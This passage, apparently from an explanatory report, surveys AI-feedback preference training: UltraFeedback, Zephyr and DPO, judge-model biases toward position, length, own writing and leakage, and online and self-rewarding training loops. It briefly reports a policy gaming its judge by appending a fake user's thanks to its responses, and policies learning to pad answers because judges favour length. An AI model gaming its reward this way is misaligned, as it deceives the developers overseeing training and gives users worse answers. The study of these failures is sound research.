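UltraFeedback covers a much wider range of requests than summaries and Anthropic's conversations. Cui and colleagues took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to small open models. It included several sizes of the same family so that a family's style would not reliably indicate quality.

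GPT-4 then scored each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It had a written description of what each score meant, saw all four responses together so that its standard would stay consistent, and had to give a reason for each score. Invented scores for one prompt might look like this:

| Response | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Mean |
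|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.50 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.25 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.25 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.25 |

Cui and colleagues used their data to train a reward model. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Hugging Face turned the same scores into pairs for DPO. They labelled the response with the highest mean score "chosen" and a random one of the other three "rejected". They chose at random instead of always taking the worst response because this made the pairs more varied and the two responses in each pair harder to tell apart.

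In the example, A is the chosen response, and the rejected response is as likely to be B as D. DPO gives both pairs the same label, although A scores a quarter of a point higher than B and more than two points higher than D. B is also more truthful than A, so if those two are paired, the policy learns to prefer the less truthful response. This happens because the mean gives a point of truthfulness the same weight as a point of helpfulness.

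Zephyr started from Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The team fine-tuned it on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5, then ran DPO with β = 0.1. The peak learning rate for DPO was a fortieth of the rate for fine-tuning, which fits Lambert's account that developers found DPO needed very small steps. A training run took two to four hours on 16 GPUs, or at most about three GPU-days. OpenAI's larger summarisation policy had needed about 320 GPU-days on older hardware.

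On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers out of 10, Zephyr scored 7.34 and Llama 2 Chat 70B scored 6.86. The Llama model is ten times the size of Zephyr, and Meta had trained it with a large amount of human feedback. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares answers with those of an older OpenAI model, Zephyr's win rate was 90.6% and Llama's was 92.7%.

These results are strong evidence that a small team could do preference training without human labels. They are weaker evidence about the model's quality, because GPT-4 both labelled the pairs and scored the finished model, and no people compared the models. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 is biased towards models trained on its outputs and towards long answers that may be wrong.

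### Choosing which responses to compare

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the UltraFeedback process with newer models. Thirty open models answer each prompt, and the judge is Qwen 3 235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The main change is how the process selects pairs. Small reward models predict the score of every response and how uncertain each prediction is. The system then picks two responses that are likely to differ greatly in quality, and the judge labels only those two. The new labels improve the predictions for the next batch of prompts.

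The researchers used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on the resulting pairs. The model did better when trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs than on 60,000 picked at random or by the original UltraFeedback rule. With the full set of prompts, the better of their two selection methods raised the average score on four benchmarks by 12.7 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the original rule. The largest gain was on AlpacaEval 2, where another judge model compares answers. The method raised that score by 25.9 points, compared with 7.2 for the original rule, and also did better on truthfulness, instruction-following and mathematics.

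Replacing human labels with a model's reduces the labelling work, but all thirty models still have to answer every prompt. All the tests of the trained models were automatic, so it is unclear how much of the improvement people would notice.

### Asking for a score or a choice

RLAIF's main experiments asked the judge to choose between two responses, while UltraFeedback asked for scores. The GPT-5 experiment described earlier favoured choices, because separate scores tied on more than half of the pairs. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Direct Advantage Regression*, which tested ten judge models on samples of 1,000 human-labelled pairs from the summary, helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. In all 28 reported comparisons, the judge agreed with people more often when it scored responses separately than when it chose between them. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, agreement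 on summaries was 79.3% for scores and 72.8% for choices.

Part of this advantage probably comes from position bias. The researchers ran each choice in both orders and averaged the agreement, so a judge that always picked the first response would be right half the time. A judge that sees one response at a time can't have this bias. It would have been a fairer test of choices to average the judge's probabilities over both orders before picking a winner, as Lee and colleagues did.

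The harmlessness results also look suspect. GPT-4 agreed with people on only 55.6% of those pairs when it chose between the two responses, but on 79.1% when it scored them. Lee and colleagues got about 70% on pairs from the same dataset by asking the older PaLM 2 to choose, so a problem with the 2025 prompt may explain the lower figure.

Ties are avoidable too. *ActiveUltraFeedback* uses the judge's probabilities for the digits 1 to 5 instead of a single digit:

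score = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + 3·p(3) + 4·p(4) + 5·p(5).

The judge's possible scores can be averaged, weighted by their probabilities, so a probability of 0.7 for 4 and 0.3 for 5 gives a score of 4.3. Whole-number scores tied on 14.7% of pairs in the researchers' test, while these averaged scores never tied. When the judge wrote out its reasoning before scoring, it put nearly all the probability on a single digit for most pairs. The averaged scores then tied on 11.3% of pairs, and the rate at which the judge picked the preferred response fell from 76.7% to 73.5%.

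So the GPT-5 result is a problem with coarse scores more than with scoring itself. Scores also show how much better one response is, which standard DPO ignores. To use this information, He and colleagues designed a weighted form of supervised fine-tuning that gives the most weight to responses that score far above the average for their prompt. They report that methods trained on scores needed three to five times fewer labels than DPO and similar methods trained on choices. But the training algorithms also differed, so the type of label may not explain the whole difference.

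Asking judges to rate responses instead of ranking them can change which response wins. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that ratings of two responses disagreed with a direct ranking of them in 60% of comparisons, for both human and AI judges. Two random choices between the responses would disagree only half the time, so the 60% presumably includes many pairs with tied ratings.

### Are the gains just from copying a stronger model?

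Zephyr learned first from GPT-3.5's answers and then from the preferences of GPT-4, a stronger model. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested whether copying GPT-4's answers from the start would have worked as well. Three of them had also worked on the original DPO paper.

They took a set of user prompts and several open base models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi. In the standard recipe, they fine-tuned each model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then ran DPO with GPT-4's preferences on the other 90%. In most cases this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval by more than 10 points over fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers alone. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers, without any preference training, did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the fine-tuning answers and the preferences,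 DPO added little or nothing. The pattern was similar with Anthropic's Claude in place of GPT-4.

The result is surprising because DPO had an advantage in the test. The same judge, with the same prompt, labelled the training pairs and evaluated the finished models. Supervised fine-tuning did not use the judge's preferences, yet the judge rated its outputs at least as highly.

Sharma and colleagues offer a toy model as an explanation, with 100 possible responses ranked by quality. The strong model's responses cluster around the 80th percentile and the policy's around the 40th. Training on comparisons between the policy's own responses moves it towards the best of them, but hardly any are as good as the strong model's typical response, so copying the strong model works better. The policy could overtake the strong model only if its own samples included some better responses for the judge to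 pick out. In the main experiments, each pair included a response from the stronger or weaker teacher, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

People find it easier to compare answers than to write good ones, but a language model can write an answer as easily as it can judge one, and sometimes with less compute, because a judge has to read two answers.

Zephyr scored 6.64 on MT-Bench after its first round of fine-tuning. Further fine-tuning on the top-rated UltraFeedback responses lowered the score to 6.19, while DPO on pairs from the same data instead raised it to 7.00. On this benchmark, learning from comparisons worked better than copying the best responses. However, those responses came from a mixture of 17 models, not from GPT-4 alone, and on AlpacaEval the gain from DPO was only 0.4 points, well within the margin of error.

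RLAIF also worked without a stronger model. In one test, the judge was the extra-small PaLM 2, the same size as the policy, and it agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs. Raters still preferred the trained policy's summaries to the SFT model's in 68% of comparisons (59% after adjusting for length). For helpful dialogue, the researchers used the starting policy as the judge, with its scores as the reward, and the trained policy won 66% of comparisons. Neither policy had a stronger model's outputs to imitate, so the judgments themselves must have carried useful information. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) likewise argues that a stronger judge does not always give much better feedback.

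*ActiveUltraFeedback* has the best evidence that DPO does more than copy the chosen responses. One selection method it tested tends to pick two strong responses, with the chosen ones averaging 4.86 on the judge's five-point scale and the rejected ones 4.58. The paper's own method had slightly worse chosen responses, at 4.75, but much worse rejected ones, at 1.97. Training on the first method's pairs raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, compared with 12.7 for the second. If the policy were only imitating the chosen responses, the first set should have worked at least as well.

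That experiment did not include a model fine-tuned on the chosen responses alone, so it does not show that DPO beats imitation. A developer with access to a much stronger model's answers should still try fine-tuning on them first, as Sharma and colleagues did, but the developer of the strongest model available has no such answers to use.

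## Where judge models and people disagree

In experiments so far, judges have usually agreed with people on two-thirds to four-fifths of pairs. But two judges with the same agreement rate can have very different effects on a policy trained on their labels.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose the longer of two answers is the better one in 80% of the pairs in a dataset. A judge that gets a random 20% of the pairs wrong then has the same 80% accuracy as a judge that always picks the longer answer, which is wrong whenever the shorter answer is better.

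Random errors by the judge mostly slow learning down. If 60% of people prefer one kind of answer to another, and a judge's labels match people's choices except for a random 20% that are flipped, the labels favour that kind of answer 56% of the time. They still favour the answer most people prefer, but the margin over an even split falls from ten percentage points to six, so detecting the preference as reliably takes nearly three times as many labels.

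Collecting more labels from the second judge does not help, because it always picks the longer answer. The policy may improve at first, since longer answers in this dataset usually are better, but the labels never favour a shorter answer, so the policy has no signal to stop adding words. Training can therefore amplify the error well beyond the 20% of pairs where it started.

Random errors can still do some harm in DPO, because a policy that sees the same pairs many times can memorise the mistakes.

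### Order of presentation

Many judges favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. To measure this, researchers show the judge each pair in both orders and check whether the verdict changes. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 open models this way on eight sets of human-labelled pairs. The judges' ordinary verdicts agreed with people on 57.7% of pairs on average, and averaging over both orders raised this to 62.5%. Some of the models were very small, so a carefully chosen judge would probably do better.

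The policy's training data doesn't include the order in which the judge received the answers. If that order was random, the judge's position bias adds only random errors to the labels. But if the developer always put one model's answers first, the policy would learn to write more like that model or less like it, depending on which position the judge favours. Averaging over both orders, as the RLAIF study did, avoids the problem but doubles the number of calls to the judge.

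### Length

Length bias is harder to measure because a longer answer is often better. LLMBar, a benchmark for judges, addresses this with adversarial pairs in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. The 50 judges agreed with people on only 45.6% of these pairs, averaged over both answer orders, which is worse than chance. Nearly three-quarters of the judges scored below 50%, although the median for all 50 on the benchmark's easy pairs was 89%. Always picking the shorter answer would have scored 79.9% on the adversarial pairs.

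The judges' average accuracy on the adversarial pairs was 48.3%, and it fell when corrected for the order of the outputs. A judge that chooses by position is right half the time, so position bias had partly hidden the length bias.

Mukherjee and Sitaram also used DPO to train small policies on these pairs, with labels from either people or one of the judges. The judge's labels were right about 53% of the time. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters agreed with people on 46.3% of held-out pairs after training on the judge's labels, and on 82.5% after training on human ones. For a policy twice the size, the figures were 62.5% and 86.3%. Both policies therefore scored more than 20 percentage points lower with the judge's labels. The test had only 80 pairs, so the smaller policy's 46.3% may reflect guessing rather than a preference for worse answers.

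The pairs in this experiment were chosen to mislead judges, and ordinary training data would do less damage. The policy probably learns from such data to write more than the reader needs, which is one reason answers tend to get longer during DPO.

### Preference for the judge's own writing

A judge may also favour text that it wrote. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Preference Leakage* that a preview version of GPT-4 ranked one place higher on AlpacaEval 2, where it was the judge, than on LMArena, where people vote on anonymous answers. This is weak evidence, because it is a difference of one place for one model, and the two leaderboards use different questions.

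If a judge labels pairs that include its own answers, its preference for its own writing trains the policy to imitate it. UltraFeedback had this weakness, because GPT-4 both judged the answers and wrote some of them. But GPT-4 was probably also the best writer among the models used, so its high scores for itself would have been partly deserved. A developer can avoid the problem by leaving the judge's answers out of the pairs, though that may mean losing the best ones.

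### Preference leakage

In a related bias, which Li and colleagues call preference leakage, a judge favours a model trained on data from that judge or from a closely related model. Excluding the judge's own answers does not remove this bias.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers. The three resulting "students" competed in pairs, with all three original models as judges. For each student in a match, the researchers took its win rate under its own teacher and its average win rate under the two teachers involved:

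leakage = (win rate under own teacher − average win rate) / average win rate.

The leakage score for the match is the mean of the two students' leakage values. For example, suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o is the judge and 40% when Gemini is. Its average is 50%, and 60% is 20% higher than that, so its leakage is 20%. If there are no ties, Gemini's student wins 60% when Gemini is the judge and 40% when GPT-4o is, so its leakage is also 20%, and the match scores 20%.

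The table gives average scores for students of GPT-4o and Gemini, and the win rates each score would imply if the two students were equally good.

| Link between the judge and the student's training | Leakage score | Implied win rates under own and rival judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge wrote the answers used for SFT | 23.6% | 62% and 38% |
| A model from the same series as the judge wrote them | 8.9% | 54% and 46% |
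| An older or newer series from the same company wrote them | 2.8% | 51% and 49% |
| Judge only labelled pairs for DPO | 5.2% | 53% and 47% |

Training on a judge's choices therefore causes much less leakage than training on its text. This is reassuring for DPO, but many developers train on both, as the Zephyr team did with output from OpenAI's models.

The comparison between the students of GPT-4o and Llama gave a score of about zero. Neither judge may have been biased, but the score measures only how far two judges differ, so it would also be zero if both had the same bias. It also does not show which judge is closer to human preferences.

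Preference leakage is mainly a problem for evaluation, because it can make a new model look better than it is. It is also hard to notice. The judges did no better than guessing when asked to identify their own students' answers, but a small trained classifier correctly identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time.

### Formatting and confident tone

That classifier must have picked up on something in how the students write. To find out what influences the judges, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers, keeping the content but removing one kind of feature at a time. In the match between the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, leakage fell from 17.5% to 9.8% without the original formatting and to 9.0% without the original style, which includes sentence rhythm and tone. Replacing individual words and phrases lowered it to 11.2%. (The starting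 figure differs from the table because this test used a newer Gemini model as a judge.)

The same method can measure a judge's general preference for headings or bullet points. If changing only the layout changes the verdict, the judge is responding to the layout, and a policy trained on its labels will learn to use the layout the judge prefers even when it doesn't suit the question.

Confident tone is harder to separate from content, because "the bridge opened in 1932" and "the bridge probably opened in 1932" make different claims. The confident version is better if the date is right and worse if it is wrong, but a judge model without the correct date can compare only the tone. In the 2023 dialogue experiment, when a response gave only "11" as the sum of seven and two, GPT-4 called it direct and accurate. A policy trained on such verdicts would learn to produce confident statements whether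 or not they were correct.

### Why judges agree with each other

A developer who distrusts one judge might poll several. If five judges were each right on 70% of pairs and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 84% of the time. But if they all made the same mistakes, they would always agree, and the vote would be right only 70% of the time.

Real judges are somewhere in between. They learned from much of the same text, and many also learned from one another's outputs. Mukherjee and Sitaram found direct evidence of shared biases inside the models. They identified the patterns of internal activity that carry bias in one judge, and the corresponding patterns also shifted another judge's scores. Most of the 50 judges scored below chance on the adversarial LLMBar pairs, so polling more of them would probably have produced the wrong answer with greater confidence.

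Using a second model to check the judge's reasoning has the same problem. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys such systems. One improved precision by over 15% on a benchmark of judges, but the systems have reduced order bias only modestly, and biases that the models share remain an open problem. Checking whether judges agree helps find careless errors, but only a comparison with people can show whether the judges are right.

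### Signals inside the judge, and judges trained against bias

A judge that gives the wrong verdict may still contain the information needed for the right one. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested this with probes, which are small classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. They trained the probes on human labels and left the judges unchanged. On the adversarial LLMBar pairs, the probes agreed with people 84.6% of the time, compared with 45.6% for the judges' own verdicts.

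A probe could do well on that benchmark by learning that the shorter answer usually wins. The researchers therefore removed the influence of length, position and other surface features before training, and the probes still reached 68.6%. Probes trained on shuffled labels got 50.7%, so the judges seem to contain some information about quality that their verdicts don't reflect. Probe labels also made better training data. The smaller DPO policy agreed with people on 78.7% of held-out pairs when trained on a probe's labels, close to the 82.5% it reached with human labels.

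The probes' advantage over the verdicts largely disappears on more ordinary data. On pairs from LMArena, the probes agreed with people 63.1% of the time and the verdicts 61.6%. On Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations, the probes did slightly worse than the verdicts. Probes work well for correcting judges misled by surface features, but most of the disagreement with people on ordinary pairs has some other cause.

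Removing a bias does not necessarily improve a judge's verdicts either. In the same study, deleting the internal pattern that carried length bias eliminated the bias, and slightly reversed it, but did not change the judge's agreement with people.

Training a judge to resist bias has had a similarly limited effect. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge in three stages. It first learned to apply written criteria. DPO then taught it to give the same verdict when the answers changed only in order, length or formatting. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it for making its scores consistent with its choices. The judge's agreement with human labels on a test set rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. Leaving out the DPO stage lowered the final figure by only 1.1 points, to 75.7%, while leaving out the first stage lowered it by 2.8 points.

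### What written criteria miss

Developers usually give a judge its criteria in a prompt, which works only if someone can put the criteria into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of people's preferences can be written down. They collected 2.8 million texts with records of how people received them, including upvotes on stories and jokes, accepted answers to mathematics questions, and prizes for academic papers.

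One study compared two methods of predicting which texts people preferred in each of 42 tasks. The first method used only checks that a program could run and written criteria, which language models proposed and then used to score the texts. The second was a model trained directly on the texts and the preferences, so it could learn patterns that nobody had described. If the first method picked the preferred text 60% of the time and the second 70%, the first would capture half of the predictable preference, since guessing gets 50%.

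By this measure, written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. These are field averages, and individual tasks varied a lot. On a joke forum, criteria captured about 85% of the preference behind upvotes, which was more than the researchers had expected.

Poor criteria do not seem to explain the gap, which remained after the researchers used four methods to search for better ones, optimised the wording of each, and estimated the value of any they had missed. Another possible explanation is that the trained model had learned something unrelated to quality, such as the time of day when a story was posted. The researchers removed the influence of many such factors, but it is difficult to be sure that they found them all.

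The gap also depends on whose preferences count. There was no gap for stories on editors' best-of lists, but for stories that the public rated, the criteria captured only 57%. A detailed prompt might therefore be enough for a judge that stands in for an editor, but not for one meant to predict what a large audience will enjoy.

When Spangher and colleagues made a preference model weight written criteria more heavily, it captured fewer of the preferences that the criteria did not cover. A policy trained on a judge's written criteria for fiction could likewise produce stories that meet every criterion but are less enjoyable to read than before.

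### Judging research proposals

Research proposals are another kind of text that no program can check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers assessed each group of proposals alone, then discussed them in pairs and could revise their scores.

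The researchers' initial preferences agreed only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for preferences they held with strong confidence. The benchmark keeps only confident preferences with scores at least two points apart, which leaves 92 pairs with an estimated human agreement of 77%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of pairs, and nearly all the others scored statistically no differently from chance. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the ranking is unreliable, but the gap between models and people is fairly clear. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

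The conditions were not quite equal, since the people could discuss the proposals and the models could not. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the researchers also posted *TASTE*, estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable had used little reasoning and no web search. Both the people and Fable might do better with more time. Nobody carried out the proposed research to see which proposals worked, so the researchers may also share a mistaken view of what makes a good proposal.

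Models do much better when they can learn from results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on a fixed AI research problem, and a separate model wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human expert attempts, needing less than half the computing time to reach the same score. It saw the result of each experiment before planning the next. A judge of proposals has to predict which idea will work without trying either, which is closer to what judges do when they label preference pairs.

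### Which biases come from people

People have some of the same faults as judge models. A rule based only on length predicts people's choices 59% of the time on LMArena and 62% of the time on MT-Bench, presumably by favouring the longer answer. People also often disagree with each other. On MT-Bench, two people agree on 64.6% of pairs, while the average judge model in Mukherjee and Sitaram's panel agreed with people on 69.7%, averaged over both answer orders. On everyday questions, then, a typical judge model predicts a person's choice about as well as another person would.

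Preference for its own writing and preference leakage are biases that come from the judge model, since a hired labeller has usually written neither answer and trained neither model. Order bias probably does too. The order of the answers can also influence people, but a judge model's sensitivity to it has more to do with how the model processes a prompt than with human taste.

Judge models' preferences for length, formatting and confidence probably come at least partly from people. The models learned from human writing, and most were also trained on preference labels from people or from other models trained on human labels. But judges can favour these features more strongly than careful people do. On the adversarial LLMBar pairs, human labellers usually chose the shorter answer, while most judges did not.

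Comparing a judge with ordinary human labels will reveal a bias that only the judge has, but a bias it shares with the labellers is harder to detect because it raises their agreement. If hurried labellers and the judge both prefer padded text, the judge will look accurate and the policy will still learn to pad. Finding such errors takes more careful human judgments than most datasets contain. In the *TASTE* study, some initial disagreements between two researchers arose because one had misread a proposal, which they discovered only when they talked it over.

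## A judge inside the training loop: online AI feedback and self-rewarding models (2024)

Zephyr's developers collected all their preference pairs before DPO began, but a judge model can also label new responses as soon as the policy generates them. In 2024 several groups put the judge inside the training loop, and one of them had the policy score its own responses instead of using a separate judge.

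### Why fixed pairs go stale

Offline pairs can differ from what the policy writes from the start if another model wrote them, or later as training changes the policy. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, point out that supervised fine-tuning on their responses reduces the initial mismatch but can't prevent the later one.

To check that the initial mismatch is real, they took pairs of responses written by GPT-2 Large and had a PaLM 2 model answer the same prompts. GPT-2 Large assigned much lower probabilities to the PaLM 2 responses than to its own, even the rejected ones.

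As a policy changes during training, a fixed set of preference pairs can leave its new faults uncorrected. Suppose the pairs teach the policy to write specific summaries instead of vague ones. After a thousand steps its summaries are specific, but some of the details are invented. Training on the old pairs still penalises vagueness, but those pairs may contain no examples of invented details.

### The online AI feedback loop

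Guo and colleagues call their remedy online AI feedback (OAIF). It repeats four steps:

1. The current policy writes two responses to a prompt.
2. The judge chooses the better one.
3. The policy takes one DPO step on that pair, with the original SFT model as the reference model.
4. The updated policy writes the next two responses.

Each step in the experiments used 128 prompts. Changing the policy's parameters also changes which pairs it would produce, but the researchers ignore this and compute the gradient as if the pairs came from a fixed dataset.

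The loop needs a lot of labels. The policy's behaviour changed visibly after about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 pairs. At the prices Lee and colleagues estimated for Reddit summaries in 2023, labelling that many pairs would cost about $15,000 with GPT-4 and $170,000 with people.

The policy was the extra-small PaLM 2 and the judge was the large one. Both models and all three tasks (Reddit summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue) were the same as in Google's RLAIF study. The researchers compared this "online DPO" with offline DPO on the existing human-labelled pairs.

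On summaries, offline DPO's win rate against the SFT model dropped sharply at around step 3,500. Online DPO kept improving and was ahead from about step 4,000. By step 3,500 the offline run had processed 448,000 pairs. If it used all 64,832 of OpenAI's comparisons, it had gone through each one about seven times, so the model may have been memorising them.

The researchers picked the best version of each policy for the human ratings, so the late drop does not explain the results. Three raters scored each response from 1 to 5.

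| | Online DPO won | Tie | Offline DPO won | Mean quality, online | Mean quality, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Helpful dialogue | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmless dialogue | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 | 3.57 |

The percentages for summaries match 58 wins, 26 ties and 7 losses, so the test may have covered as few as 91 posts. Even with that few, the margin is too wide to be due to chance.

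The team used a different model, Gemini Pro, for automatic evaluation, so that a policy would be less likely to score well by exploiting quirks of the judge that trained it. Gemini Pro agreed with people on about 70% of pairs, much like PaLM 2. The two models come from the same company and may still share biases, so the human ratings are stronger evidence. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of which pairs to label in online DPO, also uses separate models for labelling and evaluation.

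### Fresher pairs or better labels?

The comparison has a serious confound. PaLM 2 labelled the fresh online pairs, while people had labelled the old offline pairs. Online DPO could have won because PaLM 2's labels were better rather than because the pairs were newer.

The researchers also trained with smaller judges, which helps separate the two explanations. The table gives online DPO's win rates on summaries, with Gemini Pro as the evaluator.

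| Judge used in training | Against the SFT model | Against offline DPO | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 extra-small | 82% | 36% | 50% |
| PaLM 2 small | 87% | 47% | 64% |
| PaLM 2 large | 95% | 82% | 87% |

With the extra-small judge, online DPO lost to offline DPO, although its pairs were just as fresh as with larger judges. Human raters saw less of a difference, giving the two policies average scores of 3.41 and 3.46. In both evaluations, fresh pairs labelled by the weak judge did not beat human labels.

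In another test, the team ran online DPO with pairs still sampled from the current policy, but labelled them with the fixed reward model from its RLAIF baseline. That model had been trained on the large PaLM 2's preferences. The resulting policy won less than 30% of comparisons with the one trained on PaLM 2's direct judgements. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the reward model becoming outdated as the policy changed, but it may also have approximated PaLM 2's preferences poorly from the start.

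### Changing the judge's prompt

Online DPO produced much longer responses than the other methods. People and judge models both tend to favour longer responses, so the researchers grouped the summaries by length and compared the human scores within each group. Online DPO still scored highest.

Changing the judge's prompt also easily changed the length of the policy's responses. On the helpfulness task, they averaged about 120 tokens with the standard prompt, about 90 when the prompt told the judge to favour "helpful and short" responses, and about 40 with "helpful and very short". Human quality scores also fell, from 4.08 to 3.72 and then 3.26. The SFT model scored 3.19, so the shortest responses had lost nearly all of the improvement over it.

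The policy also exploited a gap in the judge's prompt. In early experiments, it began adding an imaginary user's reply to its responses, such as "That's very helpful, thank you!" After noticing this, the team stopped it by adding one sentence to the prompt telling the judge to count such responses as unhelpful.

### Comparisons with the same source of labels

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, removed the confound by giving the online and offline methods the same information. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model as the gold-standard judge and used it to relabel four public datasets. The offline policy trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online policy, they trained a smaller judge on the same pairs and used it to label the policy's fresh responses. Both policies used IPO, a method closely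 related to DPO that has a squared-error loss.

The online policies generally beat the offline ones at the same KL divergence, and their best results were better on all four datasets. Both kinds eventually got worse with further training. The online advantage is surprising because the smaller judge's only information about the gold standard came from pairs that were already available to the offline policy.

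To find out why, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them in random order, since the original order would simply repeat the online run. The shuffled pairs worked little better than the ordinary offline data, except on one dataset of chatbot conversations. Slight shuffling did no harm. So variety alone does not explain the advantage, and it seems to matter that the policy trains on each pair while it is still writing similar responses.

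Better responses didn't close the gap either. When both responses in each pair came from the finished online policy, offline training barely improved on the SFT model. It worked better when at least one response came from the SFT model, where training starts.

The offline policies were better at ranking the original preference pairs, which is what the loss trains them to do. Their implicit rewards ranked 60–70% of the pairs correctly, compared with about half for the online policies. The offline policies achieved this partly by making the chosen responses less likely and the rejected ones even less likely. The loss allows this because it depends only on the gap between the two.

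These policies were small, most with 770 million parameters, and no humans rated their output. The comparison also does not account for the extra computing that online training needs.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a simpler test on a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The starting policy wrote the offline responses, so there was no initial mismatch. In every run, the same reward model labelled the responses to ordinary requests, and a program labelled the mathematics answers by checking them. The DPO runs differed mainly in how often the researchers replaced the model that wrote the responses with the latest version of the policy.

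| Latest policy takes over the writing | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 27.3% | 32.0 | 47.4% |
| Never (offline DPO) | 53.2% | 39.4 | 53.7% |
| Every 100 steps | not reported | not reported | 58.9% |
| Every 10 steps | 81.6% | 61.1 | 57.2% |
| Every step (online DPO) | 83.1% | 62.8 | 58.7% |

The length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if its answers were the same length as its rival's. GPT-4 judged the answers in AlpacaEval and in Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult requests. A program marked the mathematics tests, so the improvement on them does not depend on a judge's preferences.

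The 83.1% win rate on AlpacaEval 2 calls for more caution. It is measured against GPT-4 Turbo, and an 8-billion-parameter model that beats GPT-4 Turbo five times out of six has probably learned to write what GPT-4 rates highly. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, online DPO still scored much higher than offline DPO, at 60% against 38%.

Refreshing every 10 steps, or every 100 for mathematics, worked about as well as refreshing every step. A developer can therefore generate and label responses in large batches, which is easier than running the judge at every training step. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* describes an option that needs even less computation, which is to generate one batch from the policy before training and mix it with existing pairs.

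### When fresh pairs do not help

Fresh pairs can only be as good as the responses the policy can write. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared on-policy pairs with pairs of existing UltraFeedback responses, and labelled both with PairRM, a small preference model. The table shows the percentage-point change in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

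| Starting model | UltraFeedback pairs | On-policy pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr 7B after SFT only | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| The same Zephyr after a round on UltraFeedback pairs | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters | +0.2 | −1.6 |

Zephyr gained more from other models' responses at first, but after one round of training on them it gained far more from its own. Sun and colleagues propose that preference training has two stages. A model that rarely writes a good response first needs varied examples from elsewhere, because its own samples give the judge little to choose from. Once it can write good responses, high-quality pairs close to its own output help more. Llama 3 8B Instruct and the model in Lanchantin's experiment had both already been through preference training at Meta, which may be why fresh pairs worked so well for them.

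They also offer a test for which stage a model is in. The preference model compares the policy's responses with the existing ones, and the developer uses on-policy pairs if the policy's responses win more than half the time. Llama's responses won 62% of comparisons, Zephyr's won 40% at first and 66% after the UltraFeedback round, and Phi-2's won 23%. The test was wrong for a Zephyr model that had trained first on its own responses, which won 58% of comparisons but then gained more from the UltraFeedback pairs than from on-policy pairs.

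The evidence for Phi-2 is weak. Its win rates were around 5% on a test with 805 prompts, so a drop of 1.6 points could be chance. The reversal in Zephyr is much too large to be chance.

### Self-rewarding models

In OAIF, the judge can be much stronger than the policy. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), mainly at Meta, used one model as both judge and policy, hoping the judge would improve along with the policy. They started from the base version of Llama 2 70B.

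They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. The judging examples contained reasoning and scores written by a model, but the team kept only those whose scores ranked the responses as people had. The method therefore still relies on some human preferences. The fine-tuned model, M1, then went through this cycle:

1. A separate, fixed Llama model writes new prompts, and M1 writes four responses to each.
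2. M1 scores each response three times, and the researchers average the scores. Its instructions award one point each for relevance, covering much of the question, usefulness, clear organisation and expert quality, up to a total of five.
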